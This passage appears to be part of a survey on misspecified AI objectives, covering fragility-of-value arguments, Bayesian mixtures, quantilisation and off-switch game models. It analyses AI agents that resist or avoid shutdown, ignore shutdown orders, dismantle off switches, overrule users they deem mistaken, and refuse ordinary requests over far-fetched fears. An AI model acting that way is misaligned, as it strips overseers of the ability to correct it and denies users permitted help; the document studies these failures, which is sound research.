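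With a threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 of 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Lowering the comparison value to one in a million would make the bound less than four times as large. The bound becomes prohibitive only if attainability is far lower. At 10⁻¹² it is about 290 gigabytes, and at 10⁻¹⁵ about 290 terabytes.

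Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome includes every future prompt, input and log entry, and that a safe objective would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes. For the divergence alone to reach terabytes, safe outcomes must be rarer than one in two to the power of several trillion. This is conceivable if we count every possible sequence of log entries, since almost none of them describe a working electricity grid. But people don't care about most of the differences between these sequences.

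The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a blackout on Monday would be terrible learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Value learning depends on rewards being related across outcomes. For example, a reward function with a weight on safety applies to every flight, including flights the assistant has never seen.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across categories. The bound then depends on how attainable the categories are. They argue that this may not help much, because in a deterministic world a category is no more attainable than a single outcome if all its outcomes are attainable under the same circumstances.

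That assumption looks doubtful for broad categories. "The lights stay on all year", for example, covers countless sequences of sensor readings. A competent operator can usually keep the lights on, even though hardly anyone could bring about one exact sequence. If an agent could achieve even one such category half the time, the bound in the example above would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 5. The theorem would then no longer rule out that 5 bits are enough to make an objective safe, but it wouldn't prove that they are.

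The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable, so the agent can't learn anything about their wishes from the state of the world. In reality, a city full of hospitals is some evidence that people want to be healthy.

Another theorem in the paper partly supports the graceful view. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that still maximises the proxy but is penalised for departing from the policies that looked best before anyone had any information. They prove that however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation lead to better results than having no information. This requires only that some of these initial policies may in fact be better than others.

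Suppose there are two such policies, with true values of 0.6 and 0.4, so choosing at random gives an average of 0.5. The designer gives the better one a proxy reward one point higher. With the strength of optimisation set to 1, the agent chooses the better policy 73 per cent of the time, which raises the average to about 0.55. The theorem does not give the size of the gain in general or a way to find the right strength, and too much optimisation could still be catastrophic.

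All these results concern objectives that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent keeps learning people's preferences while it acts. They expect this to help, because people could react to what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from the environment what people want.

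In the simplified case, the designer needs 2.3 million bits only because she has to prepare for a million groups of outcomes. If the agent found out which group was attainable and then consulted her before acting, the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits, but the agent would consult her only if it saw a reason to.

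## Philosophical arguments: whether human values are fragile and whether a mixture of guesses protects them

The theorems about omitted attributes assume that losing one attribute can outweigh everything gained on the others. Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about whether this is true of human values. They also disagree about whether a value learner, which averages over many guesses about what people want, is any safer than an agent with a single fixed goal.

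### The argument that value is fragile

The best-known argument for the catastrophic view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human value has many components. For more than one of them, a future that lacked only that component would be nearly worthless.
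2. These components are products of human evolution, so most possible goal systems do not contain them.
3. A powerful agent brings about what its own goals favour. It is unlikely to supply a missing component by accident, and it has no reason to add one to its goals.
4. A future governed by goals that lack one of these components will therefore be nearly worthless, even if the goals match human values in every other way.

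Yudkowsky gives three examples. One mind shares nearly all human values but does not mind repetition, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another values the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, but does not care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends. A third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether the third is possible.

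Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not feel boredom, even if boredom is useful. Most agents would explore only as long as exploring helped them achieve their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity. He also argues that a very intelligent agent would not decide its goals were foolish and rewrite them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had, and the standards by which people would call a change an improvement exist only in human brains.

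The first premise is more modest than the essay's title. Yudkowsky claims that some single losses would destroy nearly all value, not that every loss would. He does not estimate how likely a learner is to lose a vital component, and he leaves much of the defence of his premises to his earlier writing. If the argument is right, the result clearly counts as catastrophic. His standard example, a universe full of paperclips, is about as good for people as a course of events unrelated to what they want, which is the orthogonal value in Marklund and colleagues' definition.

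### Wrong weights and missing components

The cost of leaving something out depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a person cares about ten things, one of which is friendship, and an agent has ten units of resources to divide among them. If value is additive, for example the average of the ten amounts, the agent can ignore friendship at no cost, because more of everything else makes up for it. If value is multiplicative, nothing can make up for a component that is absent:

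$$V = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the amount of component *i*. An even division gives a value of 1, the highest possible. An agent that knows this formula but has the wrong weights spends on each component in proportion to its weight. The table shows what various errors cost:

| The agent's error | True value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One weight is twice as large as it should be | 0.97 |
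| One weight is half as large as it should be | 0.98 |
| One weight is a hundred times too small | 0.70 |
| One component is missing | 0 |
| One weight is slightly too large, and the agent adds the components instead of multiplying them | 0 |

An agent can underrate friendship a hundredfold and still achieve 70 per cent of what was possible, while an agent with no concept of friendship achieves nothing. The last row shows an equally serious error, even though no component is missing and the weights are nearly right. That agent adds the components together, so it gains nothing by balancing them and puts all ten units into the one it weights most.

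Stuart Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* gives a similar toy model, in which value is the smallest of a hundred components. If the programmers forget one component, such as autonomy, the agent has no reason to raise it above zero, so true value is probably zero too. But if they include every component and add an error that always lies between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most one point of true value. This is the earlier guarantee for errors that are small in every situation. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and reasonably robust afterwards.

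Readers of Armstrong's post raised two objections. The first was that taking the minimum is too strict, because an agent would have to turn down enormous gains in other components if they slightly lowered the lowest one. The second was that the world contains plenty of things that nobody maximises, such as the large amounts of carbon dioxide that the modern economy produces. Armstrong replied that such by-products are exceptions, since industry mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules.

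The objection about by-products still has some force for value learners. If friendship makes people more productive, an agent that cares about production will keep some friendship. But this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because it is more likely to find a substitute that works better.

An agent can also do badly when it values all the right things and knows whether more or less of each is better. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the research by Cross and colleagues, describes a restaurant agent that always prefers more meals served and higher customer satisfaction. Its budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Its owners hoped for a compromise, but the agent may trade meals against satisfaction at a different rate than they would, and so serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

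An outcome is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The paper proves that an agent that wants more of every attribute can end up at the efficient outcome people like least, but at nothing worse. A wrong rate of exchange between attributes therefore does little harm if people would be content with every efficient outcome. But if some efficient outcomes are terrible, as in the restaurant example, even a complete list of attributes does not protect people.

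### How likely a learner is to leave something out

Yudkowsky's examples all remove a component from a goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this is an odd meaning of "fragile", because it implies little about small errors. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Machine-learning systems trained on photographs rarely forget the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace points to a website of computer-generated faces, almost all of which look normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She suggests that leaving out boredom, one of Yudkowsky's examples, is a mistake a person would make when writing down human values from memory, which seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

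Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a point. People differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values lie within this region, a future shaped by them should be no worse on average than one shaped by some other person. She concludes that the question is how close to human values is close enough, which nobody knows. She cannot think of a concrete set of values that is close enough to human ones for training to produce it, yet would be disastrous.

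One weakness of the comparison with faces is that the website shows typical outputs of its model, whereas a value learner looks for the plan with the highest score. A program that searches freely for the image a classifier rates most strongly as a cat often finds meaningless patterns. A learned model of human values could likewise be accurate about ordinary lives but wrong about the plan it scores highest.

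Human choices may also provide little direct evidence about the cases in Yudkowsky's examples. No one has ever had to choose whether to replay a perfect moment for a billion years, so a learner would have to infer how bad that would be from milder cases, such as people changing the radio station.

Cross and colleagues do construct values that are nearly right and yet disastrous, though it isn't obvious that training would produce them. In one model, researchers check that an agent's values are close to human values in nearly all the situations they sample. However strict the check, some agents that pass it are catastrophic. Such an agent might value almost every situation as people do, but give an extremely high value to the worst possible situation and a tiny range of situations around it. That range is too small for the check to catch, but a powerful optimiser would bring about a situation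 within it.

According to the paper, this proves only that such values exist. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which values training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but that is not enough to estimate the likelihood, because the choice of programming language used to measure simplicity can make the probability of any particular function arbitrarily large or small. A limit on the error in every situation would rule out the worst cases, but the paper's authors doubt that anyone could verify such a limit.

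In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point. They maintain that existing research already deals with her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

Yudkowsky has since moved away from the idea that programmers might forget something. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that machine learning produces alien drives. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises their concern in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, training rewards a system for its behaviour, so it ends up with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn rewards. These motives may look fine in training but lead to disaster when the system becomes more powerful or meets new situations. If this is right, a system's good imitation of human behaviour is weak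 evidence that it has human values.

Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but thinks the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use, is misleading. Evolution could not make early humans want to maximise the spread of their genes because they had no such concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before developers shape their motives. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but argues that having the concept makes it more likely that the system's motives will be about honesty rather than some odd substitute.

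In his main reply, he accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile, meaning that if an agent pursues long-term goals about the state of the world with extreme force, and those goals are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an agent. Developers could aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power. Its motives could be strange in many ways, as long as it refuses to do those things in the situations it actually encounters. He compares this to an image classifier that can misjudge pictures no human would, but is reliable enough for practical use.

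Carlsmith does not claim that this is safe. A system that has some long-term goals might look for harmful plans that its rules do not forbid, and strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems to turn down power when they are smarter than people and have alien drives.

For value learning, Carlsmith's reply amounts to advice to change the design. A value learner that scores only outcomes and always picks the plan with the highest expected score is the type of agent for which he concedes that human values are fragile. Its designers could include reward functions that also score actions, such as lying to the user, but the learner would still weigh a lie against its benefits. It would have to rely on its uncertainty for the tolerance for error that Carlsmith hopes to get from refusals.

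### Why a mixture of guesses may not help

Armstrong has argued that an AI system will no longer have a problem with Goodhart's law if it accounts properly for everything people are unsure of about their own values. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, had made a similar but narrower claim and then changed his mind. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he argues that a weighted average of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective. The average may be closer to the truth than any one of them and so withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

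He also thinks that a mixture gives the learner only a weak incentive to hedge, because a hypothesis's probability determines how much its values count when the learner compares options, but doesn't guarantee that the outcome will reflect those values. For example, the robot that could make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each made some of both when it was unsure which its user preferred, but only because the mixed batch contained 100 items in total. If it could make only 40 of each, it would never choose the mixed batch. Even when paperclips and staples are equally likely to be worth something, 90 of either has an expected value of 45, compared with 40 for the mixed batch, so the robot would gamble on one of them.

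Demski gives a rough condition for when the true values are safe. Suppose every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true one has probability *w*. A plan that is perfect under the true hypothesis and worthless under all the others has an expected score of *w*, and a plan with the opposite scores gets 1 − *w*. If *w* is below one half, the learner ranks the second plan higher, even though it is worthless to the user.

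Above one half, the same reasoning gives a guarantee. Some plan scores at least *w*, so the learner's chosen plan must do so too. If its true value is *u*, its score is at most *wu* + (1 − *w*), which means that

$$u \ge 2 - \frac{1}{w}$$

If the learner gives the truth a probability of 0.6, the user gets at least a third of the best possible value, and at 0.9 she gets at least 89 per cent. A learner whose hypotheses include the truth can therefore fail badly at first and still become safe as evidence accumulates, if the user survives the early mistakes. A learner that has given the truth a probability of zero never reaches those probabilities.

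Demski himself says that the worst case is unlikely to be typical. Hypotheses that remain plausible after a lot of evidence have all predicted the same behaviour, so they probably agree about a good deal. That makes it difficult to satisfy most of them while completely failing the true one. But he doubts that this is enough, because hypotheses that fit the same data agree mainly about situations like those in the data, and optimisation tends to lead away from such situations.

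A reader of his post described a more favourable case, in which one hypothesis mistakes an effect of what people want for the thing itself. Suppose an AI system thinks people may want either endorphins, chemicals that the brain releases during some pleasant experiences, or satisfying lives. Filling the world with drugged rats might score 1 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second. Giving people satisfying lives might score 0.5 on the first, since satisfied people produce endorphins too, and 1 on the second. If both hypotheses are equally likely, satisfying lives win by 0.75 to 0.5. The mixture favours the right plan because achieving the real goal also promotes the mistaken substitute, but not the other way round, a connection that paperclips and staples lack.

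### When fragility makes a learner cautious

Armstrong replied to Demski that the condition about one half applies only if the true values decline gradually as the learner sacrifices them. If value is fragile, losing a vital component causes a steep loss, and the learner should know this. An improbable hypothesis can then strongly affect the decision.

Suppose the travel assistant is considering three accounts of its user. She may care mostly about price, mostly about time, or mostly about safety. Plan A books a cheap, fast flight with the dangerous airline, and plan B books an ordinary flight:

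| | Price (probability 0.4) | Time (probability 0.4) | Safety (probability 0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The assistant books the dangerous flight, although it thinks safety is quite possibly the most important thing. If the safety hypothesis instead treats a dangerous flight as a disaster and gives plan A −5 rather than 0, plan A's expected score falls to −0.28 and the assistant books the ordinary flight. If the designers left out the safety hypothesis and split its probability evenly between the other two, plan A would win again, by 0.9 to 0.6. The fragility of value therefore makes the assistant cautious only if one of its hypotheses represents that fragility.

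The required probability can be quite low. If the safety hypothesis gives plan A a score of −*L*, and the other hypotheses share the remaining probability, the assistant chooses plan B whenever the probability of the safety hypothesis is greater than

$$\frac{0.3}{0.9 + L}$$

This is about 5 per cent for a loss of 5 and about 0.6 per cent for a loss of 50. But if the learner's hypotheses are slightly wrong, evidence from ordinary bookings can push the probability below these levels.

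Behaviour also reveals little about the size of the loss, so the designers largely have to set it themselves. If they set it too low, the assistant will risk its user's life. If they set it at a million, a hypothesis with a probability of one in three million can determine the booking, and the assistant might refuse to fly her anywhere because of a far-fetched account of what she fears. Multiplying all of one hypothesis's scores by a hundred would not change which plan scores highest under that hypothesis, but it would change the mixture's decision.

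Armstrong works out a more general version in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He sorts the things people might care about into three categories. Some are simply good, and more is better. Some, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and without them the good things are worth nothing. Others, such as suffering, become disastrous beyond some point. For any particular guess about which variables belong where, utility is

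$$U = \Big(\sum_{i} g_i\Big) \prod_{j} H(n_j) - \sum_{k} e^{-d_k}$$

where the *g* are the good variables, the *n* the necessary ones and the *d* the potentially disastrous ones. *H* is 1 as long as its variable is not negative and 0 otherwise, so one failure among the necessary variables removes the value of all the good ones. The learner averages this utility over every guess it considers possible.

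Suppose the AI knows that 10 of 100 listed variables are necessary, but not which 10. Sacrificing any one variable has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything good, so it lowers the expected value of the good variables by 10 per cent. A disastrous variable has a much stronger effect. If its *d* falls to −10, the penalty is about 22,000 points, or 2,200 on average if the variable has only a 10 per cent chance of mattering.

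Armstrong concludes that designers can be imprecise about some things, such as how many of the 100 variables are necessary, because a wrong estimate only changes the size of the penalty. But if they leave out a variable or put it in the wrong category, the learner may sacrifice it completely. For example, an AI system that optimizes only world GDP and human survival will not protect human happiness, however it combines the two.

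The protection for necessary variables is weaker than it sounds. A learner that sacrifices one of the 100 variables keeps 90 per cent of its expected value, so by its own calculation it should accept the sacrifice for any plan that makes the good variables 12 per cent better. A powerful optimiser could probably find such a plan, and would then accept a one in ten chance of losing everything. This might be a reasonable gamble if people valued the good things in proportion to their amount. But if they have already achieved most of what they want, and further improvements matter less to them, the learner should be more cautious than this formula makes it.

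The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether designers can get the relevant hypotheses into the class. Armstrong agrees with Demski that they must, and thinks they can if the class of utility functions is very large. He adds that designers don't have to foresee every future problem, as long as they specify something that would recognise problems when they arose. He also wants AI systems to add new variables as their knowledge and power grow. Demski would rather have a learning method that works even when every hypothesis is false, since a large enough class may not be available in practice. Both think better information about people's uncertainty reduces the problem, but neither claims to have shown that the problem goes away.

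### Changing the decision rule

If no mixture of guesses can be trusted completely, designers could change how the learner uses the mixture. Demski considers calibration, which requires that nobody could improve the learner's estimates just by knowing how high they were. If plans that the learner rates 9 turn out to deserve 7 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its ratings of such plans. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not guarantee this when the prior is wrong, because the learner may keep erring in the same direction without correcting for the bias.

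Calibration helps with the ordinary tendency to overestimate the options that look best. It helps much less with extreme plans, as Demski points out, because a learner can correct its estimates only after seeing how similar plans turned out, and it has rarely seen anything like the most extreme ones. An assistant can also be calibrated on average while overrating every flight with the dangerous airline, if it slightly underrates the other flights it gives the same score.

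The assistant could also judge each plan by its worst score under any hypothesis, ignoring the hypotheses' probabilities. In the example of the two flights, plan A's worst score is 0 and plan B's is 0.6, so the assistant chooses the ordinary flight even without a steep loss. But if the safety hypothesis is missing, plan A's worst score is 0.9 and the assistant books the dangerous flight, just as it would if it averaged the scores.

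Armstrong objects that this rule ignores how likely each danger is. Even if only one of a trillion trillion variables matters, the learner has to protect each of them as if it were the one. The rule can also make the learner reckless. Once one variable has gone badly wrong, the learner will give up any amount of the others for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong argues that any good reason for using the worst case, such as a known danger, could be included in the mixture as a hypothesis with a suitable penalty. He makes a partial exception for practical purposes, because people may be bad at judging their own biases, in which case a crude rule might be safer.

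A reader of Armstrong's essay described a situation in which it is right to plan for the worst case. A driver has to choose a route without being able to predict where an opponent has laid landmines. Averaging over all possible positions would be a mistake, because the opponent has deliberately put the mines where they will do the most harm. A value learner usually has no such opponent, but its own search can have a similar effect by finding the plans where its errors are largest. The worst-case rule also has a problem with the large classes of hypotheses that Armstrong recommends, because the more hypotheses a class contains, the more likely it is that every plan is terrible under at least one of them, which leaves the rule with little basis for choosing.

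One of Demski's readers mentions a way to combine hypotheses through bargaining, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. A view missing from the mixture would have no delegates. The delegates for paperclips and staples might agree to split the output even if making both was less efficient, because each side would prefer a certain share to the risk of getting nothing.

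Quantilisation gives some protection even against hypotheses that nobody thought of. A quantiliser does not choose the best plan. It starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human might make, ranks them by its objective, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The chance that it picks a bad plan can then be at most 1/*q* times the chance in the original range:

$$P(\text{bad plan} \mid \text{quantiliser}) \le \frac{P(\text{bad plan} \mid \text{ordinary})}{q}$$

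Suppose people ordinarily make 2 per cent of their bookings with the dangerous airline. An assistant that ignores safety and always picks the highest-scoring booking may choose that airline every time. One that picks at random from the top-scoring 10 per cent of ordinary bookings chooses it at most 20 per cent of the time. This limit holds as long as people mostly avoid the airline, even if nobody thought of safety.

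A one in five chance of a dangerous flight is still a poor result, so the method is most useful when ordinary plans are very rarely disastrous. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 separate decisions, this could mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 per cent for ordinary behaviour. Quantilisers also give up the chance to find plans far better than anything people would normally try, as do agents penalised for departing from a base policy.

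Demski likes the idea that greater certainty about the objective justifies stronger optimisation, which in a quantiliser means choosing from a smaller top fraction of actions. He takes this idea as a reason to doubt that representing uncertainty could ever make unlimited optimisation safe. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* also suggests quantilisers as a possible alternative to unrestrained optimisers.

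### Whether there are true values to learn

All these arguments refer to the true values of a person or of humanity. Demski doubts that these values exist as a utility function. People's preferences conflict, change and depend on how someone asks about them, so perhaps no function captures what they want. In that case, no hypothesis class would contain the true hypothesis, and it would be unclear how to measure regret, since there would be no correct values to calculate it from.

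Armstrong answers that he defines the desired utility function as the result of a process that combines people's partial and conflicting preferences according to stated rules. A class that contains all the possible results therefore contains the true utility function by definition. Demski finds this interesting but still prefers an approach that allows for people not quite having a utility function.

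Defining values in this way does not remove the risk of misspecification, because the designers may choose the wrong rules. Suppose their process gives a person's calm judgements ten times the weight of her impulses, and she thinks the result describes a duller person than she wants to be. She will not be reassured to learn that the process is correct by definition. The rules are normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot confirm.

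If values are indeterminate, however, a learner may not have to be so precise. Grace observes that a person could reach different values by different routes of reflection. Suppose three of these routes would lead someone to weigh family against work in three different ways. An assistant that settled on any of the three weightings would not have made a clear mistake, and the differences between them would not count as losses. A future in which the same moment repeats forever would presumably be terrible by all three. People can therefore recognise some catastrophes without knowing exactly which outcome is best, but a learner can do the same only if at least one of its hypotheses gives such futures a low score.

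## Models of correction and shutdown: whether a misspecified assistant still accepts being stopped

A learner whose hypotheses leave out a danger cannot recognise it, but its user often can. She may notice that the assistant is about to book the dangerous airline and tell it to stop. If it stops, its mistake does little harm. But a value learner decides whether to stop by consulting the same beliefs that caused the mistake.

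An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

### The off-switch game

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a machine uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to accept being switched off, because the shutdown is evidence about those preferences. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, quotes Russell as calling the off switch the core of the problem of control, because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too. If Russell is right, people do not need to get the machine's values exactly right at the start, because they can correct errors before much harm is done.

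The argument rests on a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering one action, whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. A rational human then lets it act if *U* is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise.

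Without her help, the robot can expect the larger of E[*U*] and 0. If it waits, it gets *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The value of deferring to her is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case. Splitting *U* into its gains and losses gives another way to write it:

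$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)]\big\}$$

The value the human adds equals the losses she prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted, or the gains she allows if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

In Russell's example, a robot called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. Even if the range runs from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel, asking is worth 0.5 more than booking at once.

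This works only if the robot believes the human's decision depends on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that sees shutdowns as random events, like lightning strikes, never gains by waiting for one.

Deference also depends on the robot thinking the action might be bad. Suppose the travel assistant has no concept of safety, and thinks a flight with the dangerous airline is worth either +1 or +3 to its user. She would approve in both cases, so deferring to her is worth 0, and even a small drawback to asking, such as taking a few seconds of her time, makes the assistant book without asking. Now suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to +1, 0.45 to +3, and 0.10 to −10, because the flight might be unsafe. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 1.8 for asking, so deferring is worth 1.0.

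The 10 per cent is more than the assistant needs. If the bad case has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and the assistant would otherwise book, deferring is worth *pL*. With a cost of *c* for asking, the assistant asks whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

With a cost of 0.1, the probability has to be above 1 per cent if the loss is 10, but only above 0.01 per cent if the loss is 1,000. The designers' prior can therefore be wrong by a large factor and the user will still get a chance to object, which is a good reason to expect graceful failure. However, if the probability is zero, it is below the threshold for any loss, and the user gets no chance to object.

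Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. If its designer exaggerates the noise, the robot becomes more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They leave the effects of misspecification to future research.

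### When the person makes mistakes

A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off on the motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar example to show that a robot should defer less to people who choose badly. They assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human lets the action go ahead with probability π(*U*). The value of deferring is then

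$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion about the action. If it is certain of *U*, it has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for several other models of imperfect human choice, and warns against building such systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

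Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of human error. Only five numbers turn out to matter: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Call the two averages *e*₊ and *e*₋ and the two probabilities *r*₊ and *r*₋. Deferring is then better than acting at once if

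$$P(U < 0)\; r_-\, |e_-| \;>\; P(U \ge 0)\,(1 - r_+)\, e_+$$

The left side is the loss she would prevent, and the right side is the gain she would block by mistake.

Neth uses the hotel example to show how few errors it takes before Rob does better by not asking Alice. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. With values from −10 to 90, if Alice always answered correctly, she would prevent an average loss of only 0.5, while the hotel's potential gains average 40.5. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading.

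Suppose the figure is 2 per cent and Alice says no. Bayes' rule makes Rob about 84 per cent sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But she would gain 45 on average if she did want it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. If Rob is free to decide after hearing her answer, it books the hotel.

Neth accepts that this is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the need to specify people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the prior correctly instead. Neth expects that to be just as hard.

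The travel assistant faces a larger possible loss, so it tolerates more mistakes. The table assumes that it gives some probability to the flight being worth −10 and divides the rest evenly between +1 and +3. It shows how often the user can answer wrongly before the assistant would rather ignore her, leaving aside the cost of asking:

| Probability that the flight is unsafe | Highest error rate at which the assistant defers |
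|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0 |

Misspecified learners tend to become falsely confident with more data, so an assistant can move down this table over time. At first it obeys a user who makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time, but later it overrules her, even though she is no less reliable.

A wrong observation model can have the same effect even if the assistant's beliefs about safety are sound. Suppose anxious travellers refuse every unsafe flight and 2 per cent of safe ones, but the assistant's designers think they refuse half of the safe ones. The assistant then treats a refusal as weak evidence of danger, because it thinks nerves are a likely explanation, and obeys only if it already thought the flight had more than a 9 per cent chance of being unsafe. With the correct figure, a prior probability of 0.4 per cent would have been enough.

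An assistant with no safety hypothesis can treat every refusal as a mistake. For example, it might consider a flight equally likely to be worth +1 or +3 to the user. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, she would refuse the flight about 27 per cent of the time if it were worth +1 and about 5 per cent of the time if it were worth +3. Her first refusal therefore raises the probability of +1 from 50 to 85 per cent and lowers the flight's expected value from 2 to 1.3. Further refusals bring the expected value closer to 1 but never below it, so the assistant has no reason to stop, however many times she refuses.

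If the assistant assumed that the human never makes mistakes, it would have given her refusal a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would then require it to divide zero by zero, and what it did next would depend on how its programmers had handled that case.

### Errors that defeat the switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games in which a programming error removes the robot's reason to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do.

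There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says. The human therefore has a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose overall, whatever she does.

Carey then adds an off switch and several common remedies, asking each time whether any strategy lets the human come out ahead on average:

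| Change to the game | What the robot with the sign error does when the human wants to stop it | Can she come out ahead? | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can order a shutdown before the risky action pays out | Ignores the order | No | The robot's reward functions include the true one |
| The programmers force the robot to obey shutdown orders | Shuts down | Yes | None |
| The robot must obey, but can avoid situations where she can give the order | Avoids them | No | The robot cannot get around the switch |
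| The robot also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the error | No, her average is 0 | Only a faulty robot wants the reward |
| Shutting down earns whatever the robot expected from continuing, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes | None |
| The compensation is the same, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | No | Avoiding the switch never pays |

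When the robot has to obey and cannot avoid the switch, the human can do well simply by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it ignores her. This gives her 1 point in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the others, an average of 0.9.

The robot is certain that the risky action is good, so it believes a person would shut it down only by mistake. Because it must obey and knows that people sometimes make mistakes, it has a reason to avoid the off switch.

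Utility indifference compensates the robot for shutting down. In these games, it works if avoiding the switch would slightly lower the robot's utility, but fails if avoiding it would slightly raise that utility. A robot might well gain a little by dismantling its off switch, for example, if the parts were useful for something else. Even if designers could keep the robot exactly indifferent, it would have no preference between shutting down and carrying on. If they added a rule that the human decides all ties, the robot would have to defer to her in every situation where she could shut it down, and it would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

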